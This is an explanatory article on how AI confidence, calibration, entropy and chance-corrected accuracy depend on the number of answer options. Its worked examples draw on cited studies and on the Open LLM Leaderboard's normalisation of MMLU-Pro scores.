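# Comparing Confidence, Calibration and Sensitivity Across Tasks with Different Numbers of Outcomes

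## What do confidence, calibration and sensitivity measure, and what changes with the number of outcomes?

Many computer systems attach a probability to their output. A spam filter may give a message a 70% chance of being junk, and a language model (a program trained to produce text) can state the probability that its answer to an exam question is right. Researchers call this probability the system's confidence. People use it to decide whether to accept an answer or check it, so researchers have developed many measures of whether confidence can be trusted. Lane (2025) counts 82 major ones in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Most of these measures depend not only on how good the system is, but also on how many answers the task allows and how common each answer is.

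What 60% confidence means depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, it is only a slight preference, because a system with no relevant information would assign 50% to each answer. With ten options, that baseline is 10%, so 60% is a strong preference. An open question, such as "name a river in Peru", has no fixed list of answers and therefore no obvious baseline. It can also have several correct answers, which split the probability between them. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compared questions with one, two, four and six valid answers. As the number of valid answers increased, accuracy rose and confidence fell, in models of different families and sizes.

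### Forecasts, guesses and entropy

K is the number of outcomes, meaning the mutually exclusive answers a task allows. A probability forecast over K outcomes is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1. In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) use the example of a program that identifies iris flowers and assigns 70% to setosa, 10% to versicolor and 20% to virginica. Confidence is the largest probability in the list, here 70%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also defines it this way.

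Since the K numbers add up to 1, the largest cannot be smaller than 1/K. The minimum is therefore 50% for a yes/no question, 33% for the irises and 10% for ten options. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-option questions, the prompt gives 25 out of 100 as the value for a random guess. A model that must state a single number can still report 10% on such a question, but then some other option must be more probable than the one it chose.

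Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs in the data. If 10 of 100 emails are spam, the base rate of spam is 10%. The chance level is the score expected from uninformed guessing. With K equally common options, it is 1/K. When some options are more common than others, the chance level depends on which method of guessing is chosen. In the spam example, flipping a coin for each email gets about 50 of the 100 right, while labeling every email "not spam" gets 90 right.

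Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average surprise:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A forecast of 100% on one answer has an entropy of 0, a 60/40 forecast has 0.97 bits, and a 50/50 forecast has 1 bit. Entropy is highest when all K outcomes are equally likely. This maximum is log₂ K, which is 1 bit for a yes/no question, 2 bits for four options and 3.32 bits for ten. Because the maximum depends on the number of options, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of forecasting systems, uses normalized entropy, which always runs from 0 to 1. Label entropy applies the same formula to the base rates in a dataset. The mailbox with 10% spam has a label entropy of 0.47 bits, while a mailbox with equal amounts of spam and real mail has 1 bit.

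All of these quantities change with the task, even if the system stays the same. The number of outcomes determines the minimum possible confidence, and base rates determine the accuracy of an uninformed guess. The maximum possible entropy rises with the number of outcomes.

### Calibration and confidence sensitivity

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In Lane's example, a system that gives ten answers at 70% confidence and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after eight of the fifteen forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration can only be checked over a group of forecasts, because a single 70% forecast misses by 30 points if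 the event happens and by 70 if it does not. The most common summary measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

With more than two outcomes, "calibrated" has at least three definitions. Confidence calibration concerns only the top probability, classwise calibration concerns each outcome's probability separately, and multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the observed frequencies. On a yes/no question the three coincide, because one probability fixes the other. On a three-option task they can differ. For example, a system that always forecasts 60/30/10 when the true frequencies are 60/10/30 has the top probability right but the other two swapped. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* ranks confidence calibration as the weakest of the three and multiclass calibration as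 the strongest, though Silva Filho and colleagues construct a rare case that passes the classwise check and fails the confidence check. So a finding of good calibration on a ten-option task, where the researchers usually checked only the top answer, covers less of the forecast than the same finding on a yes/no task. Below, "calibration" means confidence calibration unless stated otherwise.

A well-calibrated model can also give users no way to tell which of its answers are wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them. Its calibration error is near zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A second model is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, which is too high, and the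 average gap between confidence and accuracy at its two levels works out at 16 points. But a user can remove every error by discarding the answers below 80% confidence.

The rival model has confidence sensitivity, meaning that its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the extreme example of a participant whose confidence is 100% for every correct response and 99% for every incorrect one, which separates the two perfectly but is terribly calibrated.

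Poor calibration is also usually easier to repair than poor sensitivity. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), remapping the reported numbers afterwards can often fix calibration, while improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. In the examples, someone who has seen enough results can replace 99% with 0% and leave 100% alone. But remapping can't make the model that always reports 90% more sensitive, because it would only replace one constant with another.

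*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 possible outcomes. One of the 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope, and a forecaster gives the probability that each cardinal will be chosen. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true rather than one in ten.

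The same ignorance can produce high or low confidence and accuracy, depending on how the test is written. If the test has 100 yes/no questions, one for each cardinal, a forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance answers "no" every time with 99% confidence and is right 99 times. If the test is one question with 100 options, the same forecaster has 1% confidence in any name and about a 1% chance of being right. Calibration is perfect in both versions, and the forecaster knows no more about the cardinals in one than in the other.

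The word "sensitivity" has two meanings. In medicine and in the testing of detectors, it is the share of real positives that the detector catches. A filter that catches 8 of 10 spam messages has a sensitivity of 80%. *Mind your prevalence!* uses the word in this way. In psychology, Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use it for how well people distinguish their own correct judgments from their incorrect ones. They call this type 2 sensitivity, to distinguish it from the type 1 task of judging the world. If the spam filter reported 100% confidence in every verdict, right or wrong, it would have a sensitivity of 80% in the medical sense and none in the psychological sense.

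From here on, "hit rate" means the detector's quantity, and "confidence sensitivity" means how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of confidence sensitivity is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The word "reliability" is best avoided because Fleming and Lau list it as a synonym for confidence sensitivity, while weather forecasters use it for calibration. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), also calls confidence sensitivity "metacognitive accuracy", which is easy to confuse with plain accuracy.

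### One task or several

When two models answer the same questions, the number of outcomes (K), the base rates and the maximum possible entropy are the same for both, so they cannot explain why one model scores better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, says that comparing models' Brier scores is meaningful on the same data but best avoided across different data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

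Comparing models within a task is mostly safe, but in a small sample the worse model can win by luck. Confidence sensitivity also depends on how good the models are at the task itself. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random on a two-choice task. This person is right only by chance, so they cannot know which guesses were right. Servajean and Servajean tested three language models on whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's ability to tell altered sentences from intact ones, on the standard scale of signal detection theory, was more than twice that of either rival. It therefore had more information to base its confidence on, and a raw difference in confidence sensitivity could come entirely from that advantage.

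Across tasks the trouble is much larger. Hoessly ran simulations based on a US health survey in which 26.3% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. A perfect forecaster of smoking, who knows each person's exact risk, got a median Brier score of 0.168. A forecaster of osteoporosis whose every forecast was 10 points too high got 0.064, which looks far better. The theoretical best score of 0 was never within reach for smoking, because people with the same risk turn out differently. (Bounds that nobody can attain in practice are among the obstacles to reading scores that *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* lists.)

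Much of the difference comes from the base rates. Always forecasting the base rate b gives an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.09 for one that happens one time in ten. But comparisons can still mislead when the base rates match. Hoessly simulated two populations in which half of all people had the event on average. In the first, individual risks clustered around one half, and forecasts that exactly matched those risks scored 0.200. In the second, risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and forecasts with errors of up to 20 points scored better, at 0.179.

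One response is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, as *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) does before comparing two-option and four-option tasks. In forecasting tournaments, however, dividing by the score of a base-rate forecast also rescales the differences that come from skill, and *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) concludes that no fair comparison exists between tournaments with different events.

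Some differences between tasks are real, however. *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, looked at answers given with at least 90% confidence. Among these, a model named Jev averaged 96.9% confidence on questions about retrieval strategy and was right on 97.6% of them. On questions about emotions in context, it averaged 96.8% confidence but was right on 50.0%. The emotion accuracy comes from only 50 answers, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. It is also hard to attribute to the number of options, because answers given with 97% confidence should be right about 97% of the time however many options there are.

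Averaging scores over tasks implicitly compares the tasks, because it treats a point on one as worth a point on another. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the coin tosses averages a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events who improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better average, about 0.10, because even perfect foresight can improve the rare-event score by only 0.0475.

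Overconfidence and underconfidence on different tasks can also cancel out when averaged. On another pair of tasks in *MMDM*, Jev's confidence was 38.6 points above its accuracy for emotion recognition and 29.0 points below it for workflow decisions. The benchmark therefore computes calibration error within each task before averaging. This prevents the cancelling, but a point of calibration error may still not mean the same thing on both tasks.

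*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. These averages combine different kinds of tasks, including true/false trivia, science questions with four options, law-school logic puzzles with five, and estimates of a person's age at death. In another set, the models rated the correctness of answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them false, so their confidence could fall below 50% and their "accuracy" was fixed in advance at 52%. On the age estimates, even a perfect forecaster would have scored only 56.8%.

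The nine-point gap also combines errors in opposite directions, because the models were overconfident on the logic puzzles and, with one exception, underconfident on the science questions. Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern to difficulty, which is plausible, since people show the same tendency. But the logic puzzles were the hardest of the ordinary question sets and also had the most options. A blind guess is right 20% of the time on the logic puzzles and 50% of the time on the true/false trivia, so comparing those two sets cannot separate the effects of difficulty and number of options.

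## What does 60% confidence mean with two, ten or unlimited possible answers?

Confidence cannot fall below 1/K on a question with K options, so 60% is 10 points above the minimum with two options, 35 points above it with four and 50 points above it with ten. An open question has no fixed K, so its minimum can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. If one option has a higher probability, p, than another, q, moving a tiny amount of probability from the likelier option to the less likely one raises the entropy by about ln(p/q) per unit moved. Evening out a forecast therefore always makes it more uncertain, and the most uncertain forecast gives each of the K options a probability of 1/K. Each option then has a surprise of ln K, so the average surprise is also ln K. Many studies of language models use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats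 (one nat is 1.44 bits).

### The same forecast with more options

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to one answer and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining K − 1 options. The entropy is

H = 0.6 ln(1/0.6) + 0.4 ln((K − 1)/0.4) = 0.673 + 0.4 ln(K − 1)

| Options (K) | Each other option | Confidence relative to chance | Entropy (nats) | Maximum, ln K | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
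| 2 | 40% | 1.2 times | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 13.3% | 2.4 times | 1.11 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 6 times | 1.55 | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 60 times | 2.51 | 4.61 | 0.55 |

As K grows, raw entropy rises and normalized entropy falls, so the two measures rank the four forecasts in opposite orders. The forecast with 100 options is the most uncertain by raw entropy, while the yes/no forecast is the most uncertain by normalized entropy.

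Both rankings are correct. Raw entropy measures how much uncertainty is left, and normalized entropy measures what fraction of the maximum is left. The yes/no forecaster has removed only 3% of the maximum uncertainty. The forecaster with 100 options has removed 45%, but the 2.51 nats that remain are more than three times the maximum for a yes/no question. Raw entropy is therefore more useful for judging how much information is still missing, and normalized entropy for judging how far the forecaster has moved from a blind guess.

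Entropy also depends on how the remaining 40% is divided among the other answers. If one other answer gets all of it, the entropy is 0.67 nats, regardless of the number of options. On a ten-option question, the entropy at 60% confidence can range from 0.67 to 1.55 nats. On an open-ended question, it has no upper limit, because the 40% can be spread over any number of answers.

### What dividing by log K does and does not fix

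Dividing entropy by log K gives all tasks the same endpoints, 0 for certainty and 1 for a uniform forecast, but values in between can still correspond to different confidence levels. The ten-option forecast in the table has a normalized entropy of 0.67 and a confidence of 60%. A yes/no forecast with the same normalized entropy has a confidence of 82%. If both forecasters are calibrated, the ten-option forecaster is wrong 40% of the time and the yes/no forecaster 18%. A rule such as "check every answer with a normalized entropy above 0.7" therefore leaves different error rates among the unchecked answers on different tasks.

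Adding implausible options also lowers normalized entropy, which makes a forecaster look far more certain even though they have learned nothing. If a test writer adds eight absurd options to a yes/no question, a sensible forecaster will still give 60% and 40% to the original two. The entropy stays at 0.67 nats, but the maximum rises from ln 2 to ln 10, so normalized entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.29.

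The number of options can also vary within a test. A blind guess among five options has an entropy of ln 5, so a program that assumes ten options will report a normalized entropy of 0.70 instead of 1.

In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) had to choose thresholds for tasks with different numbers of possible answers. DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark that Sun treats as having ten options per question, though some have fewer. Whenever the model seemed uncertain, Sun used a second prompt to make it start again. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0%, almost as high as when the model retried every question (84.4%). On the first attempt, the model's average confidence was 55% for right answers and 25% for wrong ones.

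Sun then moved the method to MMLU, where every question has four options. Sun lowered the entropy threshold from 1.3 to 0.78 nats, which kept it at 0.565 of the maximum possible entropy (ln 10 for ten options, ln 4 for four). The confidence threshold stayed at 40%, which is four times chance with ten options but 1.6 times chance with four. On a yes/no question it would never trigger a retry, because confidence cannot fall below 50%. The experiment can't show whether rescaling the entropy threshold helped, because the model was already right on 91.1% of the questions and retrying raised that by 0.05 percentage points, or about seven questions out of 14,042.

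Sun's entropy figures also need caution. For right answers, the mean and standard deviation of the reported entropy equal those of the log loss (the surprise of the correct answer) to six decimal places, before and after the retries. Real entropies would almost never match the log loss so closely. The most likely explanation is that the program recorded only the surprise of the top answer, ln(1/p). Like entropy, this number has a maximum of ln K, but it contains no information beyond the confidence itself.

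In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured the normalized entropy of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They used MMLU, the school-science test ARC-Easy, which mostly has four options, and CommonsenseQA, which has five. In all nine comparisons, normalized entropy fell and the calibration error of the same probabilities rose. For Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, for example, normalized entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.27. These findings don't depend on the normalization, because each comparison stays within one benchmark and raw entropy would have moved in the same direction.

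Comparisons between their benchmarks are harder to interpret. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same normalized entropy on ARC-Easy (0.127) and MMLU (0.131), but it answered 81.6% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly and 71.7% of the MMLU questions. The number of options was the same, so the difference was in how well the model's certainty matched its knowledge.

Stated confidence can also change when normalized entropy hardly does. On ARC-Easy, instruction tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 49% to 90%. Its normalized entropy fell only slightly, from 0.188 to 0.173, and its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

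### The effective number of answers

Another way to make entropy easier to interpret is to take its exponential. This gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies it to a model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). A value of 1 means the model gives all the probability to one token, and a value of 4 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

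The 60% forecast has 2.0, 3.0, 4.7 and 12.3 effective answers for K = 2, 4, 10 and 100. Computing these values doesn't require K, and adding absurd options with zero probability doesn't change them. But they rank forecasts in the same order as raw entropy, and 12.3 may seem a strange description of a forecast that gives 60% to a single answer. It is that high because the other 99 probabilities, though small, have a large combined effect.

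Ecologists also use the inverse Simpson index, 1/Σpᵢ², a count that gives small probabilities less weight. For the same four forecasts it is 1.9, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. It barely grows after K = 10, so it suits comparisons in which a long list of unlikely answers should not matter much.

For longer texts, researchers can't compare an effective number per token with one per answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses the exponential to measure a "branching factor", the effective number of choices per token. Over a text of 20 tokens, a branching factor of 1.5 amounts to about 3,300 effective texts.

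### Open questions and semantic entropy

Many of those 3,300 texts would mean the same thing. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If every answer had two equally likely wordings, the entropy over wordings would be 0.69 nats higher than the entropy over answers, and the effective number would double. Semantic entropy removes this effect by counting meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe three steps:

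1. Ask the model the same question N times, with settings that let its answers vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges.
3. Treat each group's share of the samples as its probability, and compute the entropy.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney, one means Melbourne and one means Perth. The confidence in Canberra is 60%, and the semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, or 3.0 effective answers. Some versions of the method use the model's probability for each text instead of counts, so two studies that report "semantic entropy" may have computed different quantities.

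Grouping can fail when answers include extra details. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a model this same question, and several samples named Canberra but added invented details. A short answer doesn't imply the details in a longer one, so the program put the answers in separate groups. Normalized entropy reached its maximum of 1.0 even though nearly all the samples agreed. They solved this by extracting a short final answer before grouping.

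Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, allows for random mistakes by the model that judges whether two answers match. Liu proves that the entropy estimate still approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. However, the method needs the number of groups, K, in advance. K is unknown for an open question, so Liu suggests estimating it by cross-validation.

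### The number of samples as a ceiling

N samples can have at most N different meanings, so when each sample counts equally, the maximum entropy is ln N. A model reaches it only if every answer means something different. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) repeats each question five times and gives this maximum as 1.609 nats. The maximum is lower for questions with fewer than five possible answers. On a yes/no question, the most even split of five runs is three to two, which gives 0.67 nats.

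Some researchers divide semantic entropy by ln N, where N is the number of sampled answers. Pishehvar and colleagues do this to make results comparable across sample sizes, but it generally makes them less comparable. For example, if a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a sample with exactly this split has an entropy of 0.67 nats at any size. Dividing by ln 5, ln 10 and ln 100 gives 0.42, 0.29 and 0.15, so the model appears more certain as the sample grows. If every question gets the same number of samples, the division is harmless, but it doesn't change how the questions rank by entropy.

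The main result of Pishehvar and colleagues doesn't depend on this step because it uses ten samples for every question. They gave Gemma-3 1B, a small model, 250 math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A random wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a random right answer about 87% of the time (an AUROC of 0.871). A score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.647. In a separate run, the AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten.

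On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy seemed to do about as well, with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. But a simple difficulty score, computed from the number of digits and operations in each problem, reached 0.839 and 0.830 without using the model. Repeated sampling therefore showed no clear advantage over information already in the question.

### Missing meanings

Entropy estimated from a small sample is usually too low, because the sample misses rare meanings. The 60% forecast with 100 options has an entropy of 2.51 nats, but ten samples can give at most 2.30. A typical draw would contain the top answer six times and four other answers once each, which gives 1.23 nats. With two options, a typical draw of six and four gives the correct 0.67. The true difference in entropy between the two tasks is 1.84 nats, but the samples give only 0.55.

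McCabe and colleagues measured this error for five models on four sets of questions. They compared the entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples, which is probably also a little low. On HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 0.68. On BioASQ, where biomedical questions have up to 15 reference answers, it ranged from 1.64 to 2.04. The bias therefore varies between tasks and does not cancel out when researchers compare them.

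The corrections come from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The share of samples whose meaning appears only once estimates the total probability of the unseen meanings. In the typical draw from the 100-option forecast, four of the ten samples have a meaning that no other sample shares, so the estimate is 40%, and the true value is 38%. A standard correction multiplies the observed shares by the remaining 60% and gives extra weight to rare meanings, since samples often miss them. It raises the entropy estimate from 1.23 to 1.84 nats, about halfway to the true value.

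Estimating the number of meanings is harder. The same method divides the five observed meanings by 60%, which gives 8.3 when the true number is 100. If all ten samples differ, the method divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate based on how similar the answers are. Using the combined estimate to correct entropy reduced the mean squared error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83.

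Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, also used 100 samples as a reference. Counting the meanings in five samples missed the reference count by 4.2 on average, and counting them in ten missed it by 3.7. Their estimator reduced these errors to 2.9 and 3.0. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, point out that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general. From a theoretical result on sample sizes, they also calculate that ten samples are enough to estimate the number of outcomes reliably only when there are at most about 35.

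A more accurate count doesn't always help detect wrong answers. With five samples, the score that Pan and colleagues propose had an average AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.671 for uncorrected entropy. With ten samples, uncorrected entropy did slightly better, at 0.705 compared with 0.694. The correction matters more when the entropy value itself is the result, as when comparing tasks.

Better statistics can also reduce the number of samples needed. The method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) accounts for many distributions over meanings that could have produced the samples, rather than treating the observed shares as exact. It needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

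### Questions with several right answers

Even an exact semantic entropy would measure only how much a model's answers vary. If a model is asked to name a river in Peru and always gives one of six correct answers, each equally often, its entropy is 1.79 nats even though it is never wrong.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses two questions about headache drugs as an example. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 of 20 sampled answers correctly name acetaminophen. The other asks for any headache drug sold without a prescription. Again 18 of 20 are correct, but six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen. If confidence in an answer is the share of samples that agree with it, acetaminophen gets 90% on the first question and 30% on the second.

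The effect was large in the same paper's tests on 12,000 questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on questions with six, while confidence based on agreement between samples fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The model looked slightly overconfident on the first group and 26 points underconfident on the second. Confidence dropped 15.4 points for this model but only 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the larger model can produce more of the right answers. The larger model's stated confidence barely changed, from 94.8% to 92.3%, but it was far too high on both groups.

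The proposed remedy is to add up the probabilities of several likely answers instead of using only one. On the second headache question, the probabilities of acetaminophen and ibuprofen add up to 90%, which matches the accuracy. On a question with one right answer, the sum can include wrong answers too, but calibration on such questions remained good in the experiments because unlikely answers added little to the total.

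Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. In an example from Liang and colleagues, all of a small model's samples gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, so semantic uncertainty was low. Semantic entropy is therefore not a probability of being wrong, and dividing it by a logarithm does not make it one. On open questions, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* stays within this limit by checking only whether semantic entropy falls when stated confidence rises, without comparing their values.

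## How can accuracy and agreement be compared when chance levels differ?

The standard method is to subtract the chance level, c, from the accuracy and divide by the distance between chance and a perfect score:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

Accuracy can be corrected for chance by subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus the chance level. Blind guessing then scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1, however many options there are. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.40 with two options, 0.60 with four and 0.67 with ten. Each extra percentage point of raw accuracy raises the corrected score by 0.020 with two options, 0.013 with four and 0.011 with ten. Applied to probability scores, the same formula gives a skill score.

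### Knowing, guessing and ruling out

If a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the formula gives exactly the share of answers they know. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest gets k + (1 − k)/K right, and solving for k gives the formula. On a four-option test, 70% accuracy then means that the person knew 60% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the other 40% correctly.

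If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, someone who always picks option A gets 1/K of the questions right, just as a random guesser would. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about film, visual art, stage performance and games. On questions with five or more options, 28 models picked A 30.9% of the time, although A was right only 15.9% of the time. The first five positions held the right answer about equally often, so favoring A gained the models almost nothing.

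Partial knowledge is a bigger problem. Suppose someone can rule out half the options on every question and guesses among the rest. With two options, that person gets every question right and has a corrected score of 1. With four options, accuracy is 50% and the corrected score is 0.33. With ten, accuracy is 20% and the corrected score is 0.11.

The same thing happens if the person judges each option separately. Suppose they recognize any given wrong option as wrong with probability r, and guess among the options that remain. Their accuracy is (1 − rᴷ) / (K(1 − r)). For r = 90%:

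| Options (K) | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.09 |

The person's ability to spot a wrong option is the same in every row. The corrected score falls because each added option is another one the person could mistake for the right answer, and the formula corrects only for blind guessing.

### One hundred options

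Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tested how far scores fall in practice as the number of options rises from 4 to 100. Each question listed Korean sentences, and the model had to find the only one with a spelling or spacing error. The same 30 sentences with errors appeared at every list length. For each of these sentences at each length, Lee and Son drew 1,000 random sets of correct sentences and shuffled the order.

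The table gives their results with the harder pool of correct sentences. The last column gives the elimination model's prediction for 100 options, using the model described above with r chosen to match each model's four-option accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Elimination model, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 46% |
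| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 19% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 13% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 7% |

Correcting for chance hardly changes the results. HyperCLOVAX-Think's corrected score falls from 0.90 with four options to 0.20 with 100, and EXAONE's falls from 0.75 to 0.13. Lee and Son take such drops as a sign that four-option tests overstate competence. They measure them with a "Bubble Index", the share of the corrected four-option score that disappears at 100 options, which is 0.77 for HyperCLOVAX-Think and 0.82 for EXAONE. But the imaginary person in the earlier table would have an index of 0.89 without using any shortcut, so a high value doesn't prove that the four-option score was inflated. All five models did better at 100 options than the elimination model predicts, probably because they recognize some of the 30 errors much more reliably than others.

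Separate evidence suggests that the two weakest models used a shortcut, favoring early options. With 100 options, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the error was among them, and EXAONE did so 31 points more often. Prompt length explains little of the other three models' results, because adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text barely changed their accuracy.

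The long lists still help separate strong models. With the easier pool of sentences, EXAONE and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both scored above 99.8% when there were four options, but 71% and 99% respectively when there were 100.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models run by the AI company Hugging Face. Its second version, introduced in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, averaged six benchmarks after correcting each for chance. Hugging Face corrected the scores because raw scores realistically run from 50 to 100 on a two-option benchmark but from 0 to 100 on one with open answers, so the two-option benchmark has less influence on the ranking in a raw average.

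Correcting for chance changed which benchmarks looked hardest. MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems with open answers, and MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with up to ten options, had the lowest raw averages. After the correction, GPQA, a set of expert science questions with four options, replaced MMLU-Pro in the lowest two. Most models scored close to the guessing rate on GPQA, but their raw scores looked better there because guessing gets 25% on GPQA and only about 10% on MMLU-Pro.

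In another Hugging Face example, model A scores 0 on an open-answer benchmark and 52 on a two-option one, while model B scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25. Hugging Face says that correcting for chance reverses the order, giving almost 0 for A and 5 for B. But the formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20, so the corrected averages are 2 and −5, and A stays ahead. The order reverses only if scores below chance are set to 0.

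Counting negative scores as 0 biases scores upward, because it removes the effect of bad luck but not of good luck. A model that guesses on 100 two-option questions would average about 4 points instead of 0. Fan and colleagues keep negative scores, and in their results GLM-4.5v scored −4.3 points on questions about game arts.

### The MMLU-Pro error

The leaderboard's correction assumed that every MMLU-Pro question has ten options. A user, ekurtic, pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that only 83% do, while the other 17% have between three and nine. The maintainers agreed. The user proposed either correcting each question using its own number of options, or grouping the questions by number of options, correcting each group's accuracy and averaging the groups. A maintainer said the grouping could go into the next release, but the team later closed the discussion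 for inactivity.

The true chance level must be between 10.2% (if all of the 17% have nine options) and 14.0% (if they all have three). If they are spread evenly over three to nine, it is 11.5%. Under that assumption, the methods give these scores out of 100:

| Method | Blind guesser | Model with 70% accuracy in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark, assuming ten options | 1.7 | 66.7 |
| Whole benchmark, true average chance | 0 | 66.1 |
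| Each question separately | 0 | 66.0 |
| Each group, all groups counting equally | 0 | 63.1 |

Correcting each question separately gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(K − 1) for a wrong one, where K is the number of options. A wrong answer loses half a point with three options and a ninth of a point with ten. Correcting by group gives the same result if each group is weighted by its size. Weighting all groups equally gives the 17% of questions with fewer options seven-eighths of the weight. In the example, this moves the score by about 3 points, several times the original error.

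The original error hardly affects the ranking. It can't change the order of models on MMLU-Pro itself, and MMLU-Pro makes up only one-sixth of the overall average. Even if all the shorter questions had three options, a blind guesser would gain only 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 points overall.

A similar error may be larger on MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt noted that one of the benchmark's three puzzle types has two to five options, and a maintainer replied that the correction for chance assumed five. If puzzles of that type were split evenly among two, three, four and five options, chance would be 32% rather than 20%, and random guessing would score 15 points on them.

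### Different formats and answer habits

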